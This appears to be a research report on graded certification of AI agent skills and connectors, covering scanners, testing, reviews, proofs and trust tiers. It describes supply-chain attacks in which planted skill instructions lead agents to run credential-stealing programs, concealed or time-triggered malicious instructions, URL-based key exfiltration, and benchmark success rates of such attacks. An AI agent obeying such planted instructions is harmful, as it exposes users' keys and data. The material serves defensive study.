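A marketplace can lose control of a skill even if the skill's author never changes it. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to skills on GitHub instead of distributing their own copies. If a GitHub user renames their account, the old name can become available. An attacker could then register that name, recreate the repository and publish different files at the address the marketplace still links to. GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository name only if the repository had enough downloads.

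Holzbauer and colleagues tested this by registering the abandoned names, which they kept so that nobody else could use them. They found 121 skills open to takeover through seven repositories. Most had few users, with a median of 25 downloads among those on skills.sh, though one had 2,032. The number of vulnerable skills could be higher, because the team checked only repositories with at least five GitHub stars. They showed that takeovers were possible but did not report any actual ones.

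Attackers have already changed skills after a marketplace listed them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces one such campaign in July 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. |
| 5 July | Skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the originals. |
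| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository but leaves the skills unchanged. |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a setup guide that tells agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills appear on the marketplace's trending list the same day. |
| 2 August | The marketplace and GitHub remove the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. |

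The install counts for these skills eventually passed 1.7 million in total, but they include repeat installs and cover several related skills, so the number of victims is unknown. The skills stayed malicious for 22 days. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, and researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one hour.

A certificate issued on 5 July would have been correct for that day's files. A host that checked the hash of each skill's folder would have refused the 11 July version but missed the 6 July change, because the new code lay outside those folders. Anyone who ran Paperclip from the copied repository could still have triggered that code. The attacker also made several skills refer to one another, so that a harmless-looking skill could lead the agent to the malicious guide. An evaluator would have had to follow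 those references to see what the skill could do.

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill could pass every scanner the firm tried and still become unsafe later, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

### Pinning, expiry and re-review

Pinning means the host keeps running the certified version until the issuer certifies a new one. It would have blocked the altered Paperclip skills and would also prevent an attacker from exploiting an abandoned repository, because the substituted files would not match the hash. A certificate tied only to the tool's name would increase the risk, since the attacker's version would inherit it.

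Pinning works only if someone keeps the certified files available. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills that marketplaces listed, 21,800 were no longer in their repositories. They recommend that marketplaces store permanent copies. ClawHub already distributes skills from its own servers, which avoids most of the risk from abandoned repositories.

A pinned tool also keeps its security flaws. If researchers find one in a certified version, users remain exposed until the issuer approves a fix, so hosts would need to check a list of withdrawn certificates before running a tool. This list would also help with copies already installed. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users had to manually remove the malicious skills Zenity investigated, even after the marketplace deleted the listings.

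Expiry dates offer little protection against a determined attacker. The Paperclip copies became malicious six days after they appeared on skills.sh, and an issuer would struggle to repeat a thorough review every week. Expiry works better against changes that a hash can't detect, such as new attack methods or a new model. Claims about an agent's behaviour could lapse whenever the host switched to a model that the evaluator had not tested, while claims about the files stayed valid. The issuer could rerun the original tests on each new model and renew the certificate if the results were still acceptable. It would need to run each test many times, because a model's responses vary.

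Re-reviewing a tool after each change would catch more, but the amount of work depends on how many changes the issuer can safely treat as minor. Changes to written instructions are hard to classify, because adding "not" to one sentence can reverse a safety rule. A cautious issuer could treat every new script, outside address or ability as a major change and rerun the behavioural tests after any other edit. The issuer should compare each version with the last one that evaluators fully reviewed, as Common Criteria does. Otherwise, a publisher could turn a safe skill into a harmful one through a series of small edits.

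The best arrangement for skills is probably pinning combined with occasional reviews. A publisher could keep releasing weekly updates for people who want them and submit a version for certification every few months. Users who relied on the certificate would get new features later, but they would get urgent fixes once an evaluator had checked them.

This would not work for a connector that runs on the developer's server, because the host can pin only the description of the connector's functions. The issuer or the marketplace could run the code itself, but many connectors give access to a company's own database, which few companies would hand over. For most of these connectors, the issuer could certify only what it had observed on a particular date and how the developer manages changes. Users would still have to trust the developer not to change the code behind the functions.

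## What each tier would promise

The second premise behind graded assurance is that a tier can promise users something they can act on. Most existing tiers do this poorly, often because the issuer never says what would count as breaking the promise.

### A promise that could turn out to be false

If an issuer labels a text-formatting skill "safe" and the skill later ruins a document, the user can't tell whether the issuer was wrong, because nobody specified which harms the label covered. Years without trouble would not prove the issuer right either. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that people can observe a product failing, but no observation can show that it will never fail. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that does not show the password was secure.

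The issuer could promise: "Version 2.3 of this formatter cannot write outside the folder you choose, when it runs on this host with script isolation switched on. Our laboratory checked this in November 2026." A usable promise names the tool's version, the property, the conditions and who vouches for it. It must also make clear what observation would show it to be false. Here, that would be a single file that the formatter changed outside the folder.

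Other fields set similar requirements. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement whose truth people can evaluate and support with objective evidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method counts a claim as supported only for particular versions, conditions and dates. If the evidence is inadequate, the claim is "unresolved", which the method never treats as safe.

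The issuer can promise that the formatter cannot make the forbidden writes, because the host blocks them. A promise that depends on how a model reads instructions, such as "the agent asks before deleting a file", would probably fail sooner or later, so the issuer has to promise a maximum failure rate instead. An evaluator who runs *n* independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Srivastava calculates that this takes 29 failure-free trials for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker would look for cases unlike the trials.

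A precise promise also leaves many harms uncovered. The formatter could delete everything inside the chosen folder, or send its contents to a stranger, without breaking its promise not to write elsewhere. The issuer would need to add a promise for each of these. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends improving security claims this way, one counterexample at a time, because some flaw will get past any given set of checks.

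Herley warns that requirements of this kind can only accumulate. An attack can show that the existing requirements are insufficient, but no observation can show that one of them was unnecessary, because nobody can observe that a tool without it is secure. For the same reason, an issuer should not claim that every tool without its label is unsafe. Herley's 2016 Microsoft lecture slides suggest making such claims testable by comparing outcomes with and without a measure under stated conditions. An issuer could drop a requirement if tools that met it did no better over a fixed period than similar tools that didn't meet it.

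### What existing tiers promise

Anthropic labels a connector "Custom" when the user added it and Anthropic has not reviewed it. Connectors that developers submit to Anthropic's directory are automatically scanned for policy compliance and normally appear as "Community". For a "Verified" connector, reviewers have also tried each function and found that the connector met the directory's policy at the time. Anthropic says this review is not a security audit.

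Anthropic selects connectors for the deeper review if they seem highly useful to its users, rather than because they could do more harm, so an obscure connector to a company's payroll could remain in the Community group. Once a user connects it, its functions have the same access as those of any other connector the user approves. The label does affect some features, and users see a reminder before they connect a Community connector, but "Verified" means at most that someone tried the functions and they worked.

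Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard that grades the evidence for a software package's provenance, meaning who built it, how, and from what source code. Its *Build* track starts at L0, which requires nothing. At L1 a provenance record exists but is easy to forge. At L2 a hosted build service signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. At L3 the service also has strong protection against tampering during the build.

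These promises are usable, but they cover only the package's origin. SLSA does not assess whether the code is well written or whether its author is malicious, and a package's level does not depend on the levels of the libraries it uses. The author of rankaj, the weather skill that stole keys, could have packaged it on a service that met L3, and users would then have had excellent evidence that they were running exactly what the author wrote, even though it was malicious.

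OWASP has proposed a common manifest for skills with a "risk_tier" field. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* lists the values as L0 (safe), L1 (low risk), L2 (elevated risk) and L3 (destructive). The field grades how much damage a skill could do, and a separate field records which scanner inspected the skill, when, and with what result.

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* says the field is meant to support automatic policies and approvals, but it gives no test for telling L1 from L2, so two honest authors could give the same skill different tiers. If someone converts an L3 skill for a host that doesn't recognize the field, the host also drops the field and its warning without telling the user.

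**SkillFortify's trust levels.** Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, a program that analyses skills before installation, gives each skill a trust score between 0 and 1. With the default weights:

score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × analysis + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

Provenance measures the evidence for who published the skill. Analysis depends on whether the program finds that the skill exceeds its declared access. Community depends on usage and reviews, and history depends on past security problems. A score below 0.25 gives L0 ("unsigned"). L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75.

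The tier names do not always match what the score measures. A new, unsigned skill from an anonymous author scores zero for provenance and community. If the analysis finds no problems and the skill counts as having a clean history, it still scores 0.50 overall, which makes it "community verified" before anyone has used it. A signed and popular skill with a clean history already has 0.70, so it needs only 0.17 out of 1 on the analysis to become "formally verified". Bhardwaj describes L3 skills as having passed formal analysis, but the formula doesn't require this. The analysis also doesn't cover how a model will interpret a skill's written instructions.

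The score also decays when the author stops updating the skill. At the default rate, a perfect score falls below the L3 threshold after 29 days, even if the files are as sound as before. An update resets the decay, so the scheme rewards frequent changes, which make certificates hard to maintain.

**Metere's verification levels.** Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a manifest that lists a skill's abilities, such as contacting a named website, deleting files under a certain path or paying up to a certain amount. The skill then gets one of four levels:

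- "Unverified" means that nobody vouches for its behaviour.
- "Declared" means that a trusted person has examined it and attests that its effects stay within the list.
- "Tested" adds a trial in which AI agents try to take destructive actions, and the host's log has to match what actually changed.
- "Formal" requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its list. Metere describes this level as aspirational.

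Of these schemes, Metere's comes closest to a usable promise about behaviour, because its property is specific and its level applies only to the exact files someone checked. Metere chose fixed levels over a continuous score because, with a score, an agent might argue for slightly more permission than it has.

### L3 as a warning and as a recommendation

OSSASAI, an open security standard for agent systems, uses a single level for both risk and evidence, as DO-178C does. An organization needs L3 if its agent system is open to the public internet or handles regulated data. To reach L3, it must provide formal proofs and pass an independent assessment. But someone who sees only "L3" can't tell whether the system is high-risk or the organization chose to have a low-risk one checked thoroughly.

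| Scheme | Marks, from lowest to highest | What a higher mark means | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's labels | Custom, Community, Verified | Anthropic reviewed the connector more closely | Evidence |
| SLSA's build levels | L0 to L3 | The record of the package's origin is harder to falsify | Evidence, about origin only |
| OWASP's risk_tier | L0 to L3 | The skill could do more damage | Consequence |
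| Bhardwaj's SkillFortify | L0 to L3 | The skill has a higher combined trust score | Evidence, mixed with popularity |
| Metere's levels | Unverified, declared, tested, formal | There is a stronger check that the skill stays within its listed abilities | Evidence |
| OSSASAI | L1 to L3 | The deployment is riskier and needs more checking | Both |

L3 marks the most destructive skills in OWASP's format and the most trusted ones in SkillFortify. Suppose an administrator using SkillFortify's scale configures a host to install only L3 skills. If the host reads the level from OWASP's manifest, it will accept the destructive skills and refuse the harmless ones.

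### A two-axis scheme

Keeping the two grades apart would prevent this confusion. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a model for grading whole agents, rates each safeguard from 0 to 3 and separately records how strong the evidence for that rating is. It cites Common Criteria as a precedent. Its final grade still combines the two in a single count of "stripes", but the assessor must report the count with the date, the evidence and their own relationship to the developer.

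The App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* describes a precedent already in use for ordinary apps. Every app must meet the same security requirements, and the levels differ only in how a laboratory assesses compliance. The platform, such as Google, decides which level an app needs, based on factors such as how sensitive its data is and how many people use it, and the developer has no say. The Alliance has not yet extended its certification to AI applications, but the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) announced that an assessment for them was under development.

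The scheme below applies the same idea to agent tools. It is only an illustration. No issuer uses it, nobody has tested it, and its thresholds are matters of judgement. Like DO-178C, it bases its consequence classes on the worst plausible result if the tool failed or turned hostile.

| Consequence class | Worst plausible result | Minimum evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Poor output that the user can discard | 1 |
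| Moderate | Damaged or lost work that the user can restore | 2 |
| Serious | Private data in a stranger's hands, or harmful messages in the user's name | 3 |
| Severe | A loss of money or control that could ruin a person or a company | 4 |

Its evidence grades follow Common Criteria in measuring only how thoroughly someone checked the tool:

- **Grade 0:** the publisher's word.
- **Grade 1:** a scanner inspected this exact version and found nothing dangerous.
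- **Grade 2:** an independent evaluator also read all the instructions and code, and compared them with the abilities the tool lists.
- **Grade 3:** the evaluator also tried to make the tool break its promises, on named hosts and models, and inspected any server it relies on.
- **Grade 4:** a second team repeated the attacks, imitating a highly skilled attacker with full access to the source code.

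Users need to see both marks, because a tool's grade doesn't change its severity. A style guide that reached grade 4 would still be a Minor tool. The host should refuse to run a payment tool at grade 1, which would still be Severe.

A tool could ship with its evidence grade but not its consequence class, which depends on what a particular user lets the tool reach. The host would have to determine the class at installation and again whenever the user gave the tool more access or added another one.

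It is debatable whether restricting a tool should lower its class. Srivastava classifies a system by the harm it could do before counting any safeguards, so an untested safeguard cannot reduce scrutiny, but DO-178C gives credit for partitioning. The illustration follows DO-178C, because otherwise even a confined text formatter would need as much scrutiny as a tool with full access to the computer. An evaluator would have to examine the host's restrictions before lowering a tool's class.

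### A formatter, a mailbox and a payment tool

| Tool | Class and minimum grade | A promise the issuer could make | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text formatter, confined to one folder, with no network access | Moderate, grade 2 | It cannot write outside the folder. | One file that it changed elsewhere |
| Connector that searches and sends email | Serious, grade 3 | When the evaluator inspected it, the server kept no message text for more than a day. | Older message text in the server's storage or backups at the time |
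| Tool that pays a company's invoices | Severe, grade 4 | It makes no payment without a recorded approval for the same payee and amount. | One payment that doesn't match an approval |

The formatter is in the Moderate class only because the host confines it. On a host that ran its script with all the user's permissions, the script could read the same key file that rankaj stole. The formatter would then be in the Serious class, even though its files were unchanged.

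Google already treats access to email much as the scheme would. An app that can access the most sensitive Gmail data through a server needs a yearly independent assessment, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. Google's *Security Assessment* adds that the app's tier depends partly on which data it can access and how many users it has. Nango, a software vendor, says in its *Google security review* documentation that most apps that read Gmail need this assessment, while an app that only sends mail needs a lighter review.

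That distinction would suit agents less well, because sending mail in the user's name can do harm by itself and also gives an agent a way to leak whatever its other tools have read. The promise about the mail server also describes the server only as it was on the day of the inspection, so someone independent would have to repeat the inspection from time to time.

For the payment tool, the spending limit should not depend on the model's judgement. Srivastava gives the example of a server that rejects refunds above a limit regardless of the model's output. An evaluator can test such a rule directly. Even if the rule holds, the tool can pay a forged invoice that a person has approved.

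### What the host would do differently

A tier is most useful if it changes what the host does. Metere would use the tier to decide how often to ask the user for permission. The host would first separate actions it can undo, such as an edit it is holding in memory, from actions it can't, such as sending an email or making a payment. It could carry out the first kind without asking.

For an unverified skill, the host would ask before every action it can't undo. For a declared skill, it would ask only about actions outside the examined list. For a tested skill, it would do the same, but also keep comparing its log with what had changed and end the session if they didn't match. Metere's reason for reducing prompts is that people who get too many start approving everything.

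Most of the reduction in prompts therefore comes at the declared level, where the evidence is a statement from one person who examined the skill. That may be enough for posting a calendar entry but seems too little for payments. As with aviation's development tools, the evidence should be stronger if it replaces another check. If a tier switches off a prompt, the user loses a chance to catch the evaluator's mistake. Under the two-axis scheme, a host could stop prompting for Moderate tools at grade 2 but still prompt for large payments even at grade 4.

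Tiers could also determine which tools may run unattended, or which ones a company's employees may install. Bhardwaj suggests that a company could require at least L2 for every skill in production. In each case, the host should treat a missing label as the lowest evidence grade, so that removing a tool's label can't give it more freedom.

### Permissions instead of certificates

A rival view is that certificates are largely unnecessary if the host enforces permissions properly. A weather skill that can contact only a weather service and can't open the user's files can't steal keys, even if no one has examined it. The same restriction covers later versions of the skill, malware that no scanner recognizes, and honest mistakes. Users don't have to trust the developer or an evaluator the developer pays.

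Enforcement also takes far less work than examining every listing one by one, which evaluators could never do. SLSA recommends examining a small number of platforms closely and then automatically checking the many products they produce, so the central work hardly grows with the size of the catalogue. A few widely used hosts could therefore protect people from a large share of the harm.

This is a good argument for making permissions the first line of defence. Permissions are harder to enforce for skills than for ordinary programs, because the host has to restrict everything the agent does while following a skill, not just the skill's scripts.

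Permissions don't control how a tool uses the access it properly has. A mail connector has to read mail, so the permission to read it can't prevent the connector's developer from keeping copies. An invoicing tool needs to write bank details, and it could write the wrong ones. Asking the user to approve each payment helps only if they notice that the account number has changed.

Metere's own design has this limit. After each run, it compares the actions the host approved with the changes that took place, matching them by type of action and target. It would catch a deletion that nobody approved or a message that went to the wrong channel, but not harmful text in a message to the right channel or a tool that secretly copied data it was allowed to read.

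Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs and added a fault to 21,600 of them. The check found every fault and raised no false alarms in the other runs. But it detects these kinds of fault by definition, so the result mainly shows that the software implements the check correctly.

An evaluator can look for some problems that permissions don't cover. The evaluator could read the invoicing tool's code to see whether the bank details come from the invoice or from somewhere else, and could test whether the tool ever changes them.

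Certificates are therefore most useful for tools that need dangerous access to do their job. Enforced permissions and an automatic scan would usually be enough for other tools. If ClawHub had the same share of highly exposed tools as the listings that Pandey and colleagues scored, about 16,000 of its tools would still be worth certifying.

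## What evidence would support each promise

The third premise behind graded assurance is that an issuer can get evidence for its promises from someone trustworthy at an affordable cost. For some promises, suitable evidence may not exist. The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | A promise it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | These are the files this publisher released. | Whether the publisher is honest or competent |
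| Scan | This scanner found nothing it recognizes as dangerous in this version. | New attacks, and behaviour that is harmful only in context |
| Behavioural test | On this host and model, the agent fails in fewer than 1% of tasks like the ones tested. | Rare failures and hidden triggers |
| Expert review | An evaluator read everything and found no way for the tool to do a particular harm. | Whatever the evaluator overlooked |
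| Formal proof | The code cannot exceed the access it declares. | Misuse of declared access, and instructions that a model interprets |

### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, the publisher combines the folder's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner approved exactly these files. This would stop an attacker who takes over an abandoned GitHub name, because the attacker would not have the old owner's key.

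Marketplaces mostly rely on weaker checks. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub and SkillsDirectory use the publisher's GitHub login, while skills.sh has no publisher login. It lists a skill once somebody installs it with the site's command-line program.

A signature from a well-known company is useful partly because the company would suffer if it signed malware. An anonymous publisher can create a new key in seconds and start again. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found five groups of malicious skills whose authors looked unrelated but which led to the same attackers' web addresses. If each author had signed with a different key, the signatures would have made them look even more independent.

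### Scanners disagree about what is dangerous

Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners on two marketplaces. Depending on the scanner, the share of skills flagged ranged from 16.74% to 41.93% on ClawHub and from 3.79% to 27.28% on skills.sh.

Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one, and just 33 were flagged by all five.

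To check how many alarms were justified, the team sampled 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model classifier had rated as risky. They had a language model compare each skill with the GitHub project around it. A skill that runs commands on servers, for example, is less suspicious inside a well-documented server-management project. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this comparison.

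This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many skills were malicious. The model read only short extracts from each project, and the sample left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc campaign took place. An attacker can also supply a convincing project, as the person who copied Paperclip's repository did. Two researchers checked 20 of the projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign.

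Measuring a scanner's accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues used 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and tested themselves, and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed harmless. The most sensitive scanner, from Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the popular ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the popular skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off.

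It is hard to avoid because the same action can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Many legitimate skills install a helper program, run commands or request an access key.

Results also depend heavily on the test set. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from real attacks, because most of those skills delivered ordinary malware. It caught only 9.1% of the ones that stole credentials directly.

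Published figures for Cisco's Skill Scanner differ widely. Guo's and Etteib's teams tested it, as did *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Version | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
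| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 85% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues | With a language model | 96% | 23% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Production version | 15% | 0% |

The last row comes from only 78 skills, drawn from a set that Etteib's team assembled using its own detectors, so the comparison favours their method. Even without that row, an issuer could not sum up this scanner's accuracy in one figure.

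### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare, so most of the skills that even a fairly accurate scanner flags will be harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would flag 144 malicious skills and 9,984 harmless ones.

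- Of the 160 malicious skills, the scanner flags 144.
- Of the 99,840 harmless skills, it flags 9,984.
- Only 144 of the 10,128 alarms are correct, or 1.4%.

If 12% of the skills were malicious, the share Koi counted on ClawHub in early February 2026, 55% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

An issuer would give its label to the skills that pass the scan. In the first example, 16 of the 89,872 skills that pass are malicious, or about one in 5,600, compared with one in 625 before the scan.

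At the rates Guo and colleagues measured, a pass from Sentry's scanner would reduce the risk to about one in 29,000, but the marketplace would have to reject or recheck about 23,000 harmless skills. A pass from VirusTotal would leave the risk at one in 800, not much better than no scan. All these figures assume that attackers don't adapt their skills to the scanner.

Wang and colleagues' scanner looks for connections between a skill's files. In one example, the instructions have the agent prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the result. None of these files reveals the theft by itself.

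On a test set that was half malicious, 95% of this scanner's alarms were correct. The team then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. Of the confirmed skills, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks: ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh. The registries had not yet confirmed these reports.

Scan results can also be hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues recovered 57 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had identified, and reran that team's published scanner on them. The scanner detected only six. The detection rate of Wang and colleagues' own scanner varied between 70% and 95% depending on the language model it used. A label based on a scan should therefore name the scanner's version and any model it uses.

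A clean scan is probably enough evidence for a tool whose worst failure is poor output. It is much weaker evidence for a connector that runs on the developer's server, because the scanner can read only the descriptions of the connector's functions.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Testers can run a tool many times and count how often something goes wrong. For example, if an issuer wants to promise that an agent using a particular skill will ask before deleting a file, testers can count how often the agent deletes one without asking.

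The formula behind Srivastava's trial counts applies here. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that the evaluator cannot rule out with 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no failures. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

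Even a 1% limit is a modest promise, because an agent that handles 20 deletions a day could still delete a file without asking about once every five days. To promise less than one wrong payment in a million, an evaluator would need three million test payments with no errors.

Aviation faced this problem decades ago. Demonstrating that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such low rates. Running several independently written versions does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that they fail independently.

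Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Without other evidence, a program that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again.

Most agent tools don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and evaluators can run thousands of copies at once. Making the tests resemble real use is harder than running enough of them. Repeating one request 300 times mostly provides evidence about that request, but users will make thousands of different ones.

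### Hidden triggers and deliberate attacks

The rule of three is useless against a hidden trigger. A skill might steal keys only after 1 January, or only when the user's mailbox mentions a particular company. If evaluators test it in November without that company's name, they will see no failures, and they will learn no more about the theft from three million runs than from 300. The limit they calculate is correct for the conditions they tested, but the attacker chose the trigger to avoid those conditions.

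Tests can also miss attacks that have no deliberate trigger. Guo and colleagues produced 1,714 skills with malicious written instructions and ran them with a real coding agent, rewriting the unsuccessful ones up to three times. Only 75.8% ever caused the intended behaviour, and the rate fell to 62.5% when the instructions were concealed, for example in comments or invisible characters. Some of the others may be unable to work at all, but some might succeed with a different model.

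Evaluators can learn more by attacking the agent on purpose. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds 155 attacks from 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is harmless, but the skill or its surroundings contain misleading instructions or altered files. For each attack, a small program checks for specific evidence of harm, such as private text in the finished document.

The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, and in 50.3% against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GLM-5.1. The host made a large difference for GLM-5.1, since only 33.5% of the attacks succeeded when it ran in Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7 had almost the same result in both hosts. The percentages are dated because newer models have replaced several of those tested, but the comparison supports naming both the model and the host on a certificate.

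Some attacks succeeded even though the agent completed the user's task, so a test that checks only for task completion would miss them.

The team designed every case to cause trouble, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. A perfect score would show that the agent resisted these 155 attacks, but it wouldn't justify using the rule of three, because the attacks are not a random sample of what attackers will try next.

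Tests also can't show what a tool does beyond the results it returns. A mail connector could return correct search results while storing every message, so someone has to inspect its server.

### Expert reviewers disagree too

An expert can ask whether a tool's behaviour makes sense for its purpose. Etteib and colleagues describe a stock-analysis skill that sends every request through an attacker's server. The skill runs no commands and reads no private files, and the attack is a single line of settings, so a scanner could easily miss it. A careful reviewer might ask why a stock-analysis tool needs to use an unfamiliar server.

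Reviewers often disagree, however. Two members of the same team independently examined 359 flagged skills:

| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Security tools that could serve attackers or defenders | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

The team reports that 83% of its detector's alarms were correct, but that figure excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. Confirmed malicious skills made up only 36% of everything the reviewers examined.

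Guo and colleagues' two reviewers agreed far more often. They checked 300 of the generated malicious skills, using records of what each had done when it ran, and agreed on every one. These cases were easier because each skill had already passed an automatic check that its attack worked. Still, evaluators would probably agree more often if an issuer asked them "Can this tool send files anywhere except the listed address?" instead of "Is this tool safe?"

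Long documents make review harder. Etteib and colleagues had a language model look for 82 well-disguised malicious skills. It found 37 when it read each skill in full and 68 when a smaller model first picked out the five passages most likely to influence an agent. This selective method caught only 11 of 21 planted attacks in a laboratory test. Human reviewers may also overlook one bad line among pages of ordinary instructions.

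Reading a tool's code also helps evaluators design better tests. If they find a line that checks the date, they can set the test computer's clock to January and see how the tool behaves. For this reason, the illustrative two-axis scheme requires evaluators to both read the code and attack the tool from grade 3 upwards.

A review can't prove that nothing is wrong. About 80 evaluations with access to the full source code missed the EUCLEAK flaw. An issuer can state who did the review, what they examined and which harms they looked for, but should not claim that a harm is impossible because the reviewers found no way to cause it.

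### What SkillFortify proves

A formal proof can cover every possible run of a program, including those nobody thought to test. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify applies this idea to skills. It divides access into eight resources, including files, the network and the command line, and gives each one of four levels: none, read, write or admin. The analysis then works as follows:

1. The program extracts the operations it recognizes in the skill. A web address counts as at least "read" access to the network, for example, and a command counts as "write" access to the command line.
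2. For each resource, it records the highest level that any of these operations might need.
3. It compares the result with the access the skill declares and reports anything in excess.

Bhardwaj proves that if the program reports no excess, none of the extracted operations can exceed the declared access. They never need more than the level inferred in the second step, and the third step has shown that this level is within the declaration.

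If rankaj, the weather skill that stole keys, had declared only network access, this comparison could have revealed that it read the key file. But common skill formats don't require such a declaration, and an attacker could declare access to both files and the network. The levels are also coarse. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but a script can send out a stolen key in the address of the page it fetches.

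Bhardwaj's model assumes an attacker who can publish, intercept and alter skills, and change a marketplace's listings, but cannot forge signatures or break out of a correctly built sandbox, the restricted environment in which a skill runs. The guarantee also covers only the operations the analysis extracts, and the analysis may miss a command that a script assembles from fragments while it runs.

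In Bhardwaj's own test of 540 artificial skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 96.15%. With no false alarms in 270 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj's slightly more cautious method gives 1.4%.

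Both limits apply only to skills like the ones tested. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills and acknowledges that real ones, which often run programs and contact websites, would be a harder test. SkillFortify missed all eight malicious skills that imitated the name of a company's private package, because recognizing them requires a list of other packages' names.

The score is also poor evidence for the formal method, because matching the skills against known attack patterns alone found all 250. SkillFortify also has an information-flow check, meant to catch secrets being sent to an outside address. It raised 44 alarms, all on skills that pattern matching had already flagged. Bhardwaj reports that the check added no new detections, but claims the opposite in one sentence of the introduction. The test skills may have been too simple to show a benefit.

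Bhardwaj compares SkillFortify with Astrée, a program that analysed the Airbus A380's flight software with the same kind of mathematics. Astrée proved the software free of certain errors, which engineers could define exactly in advance, but nobody has a similarly complete definition of malicious behaviour.

### Why written instructions resist proof

To prove something about a program, an analyst needs the fixed rules that a programming language provides for what each statement does. English has no such rules. The instruction "remove outdated files", for example, doesn't define "outdated", so no fixed rule determines which files the agent will delete.

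In principle, an analyst could treat the model as the program, since its arithmetic is exactly defined. The proof would have to cover billions of weights and every possible conversation, and the analyst would still need a mathematical definition of "outdated".

An issuer also can't just forbid suspicious wording, because honest skills tell the agent what role to play, what to ignore and how to answer too. In Guo and colleagues' tests, two scanners that caught over 96% of attacks hidden in code caught only about a third of those that made the agent give biased or false answers. Sentry's scanner did much better, catching 97.6% of all attacks written as instructions, so these attacks can be detected even though their absence can't be proved.

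Proofs are more promising for the host than for the skill. If every file operation has to go through one small program, an evaluator could prove that this program never writes outside a chosen folder, without predicting the model's behaviour. The same approach would work for the rule that a payment must match a recorded approval.

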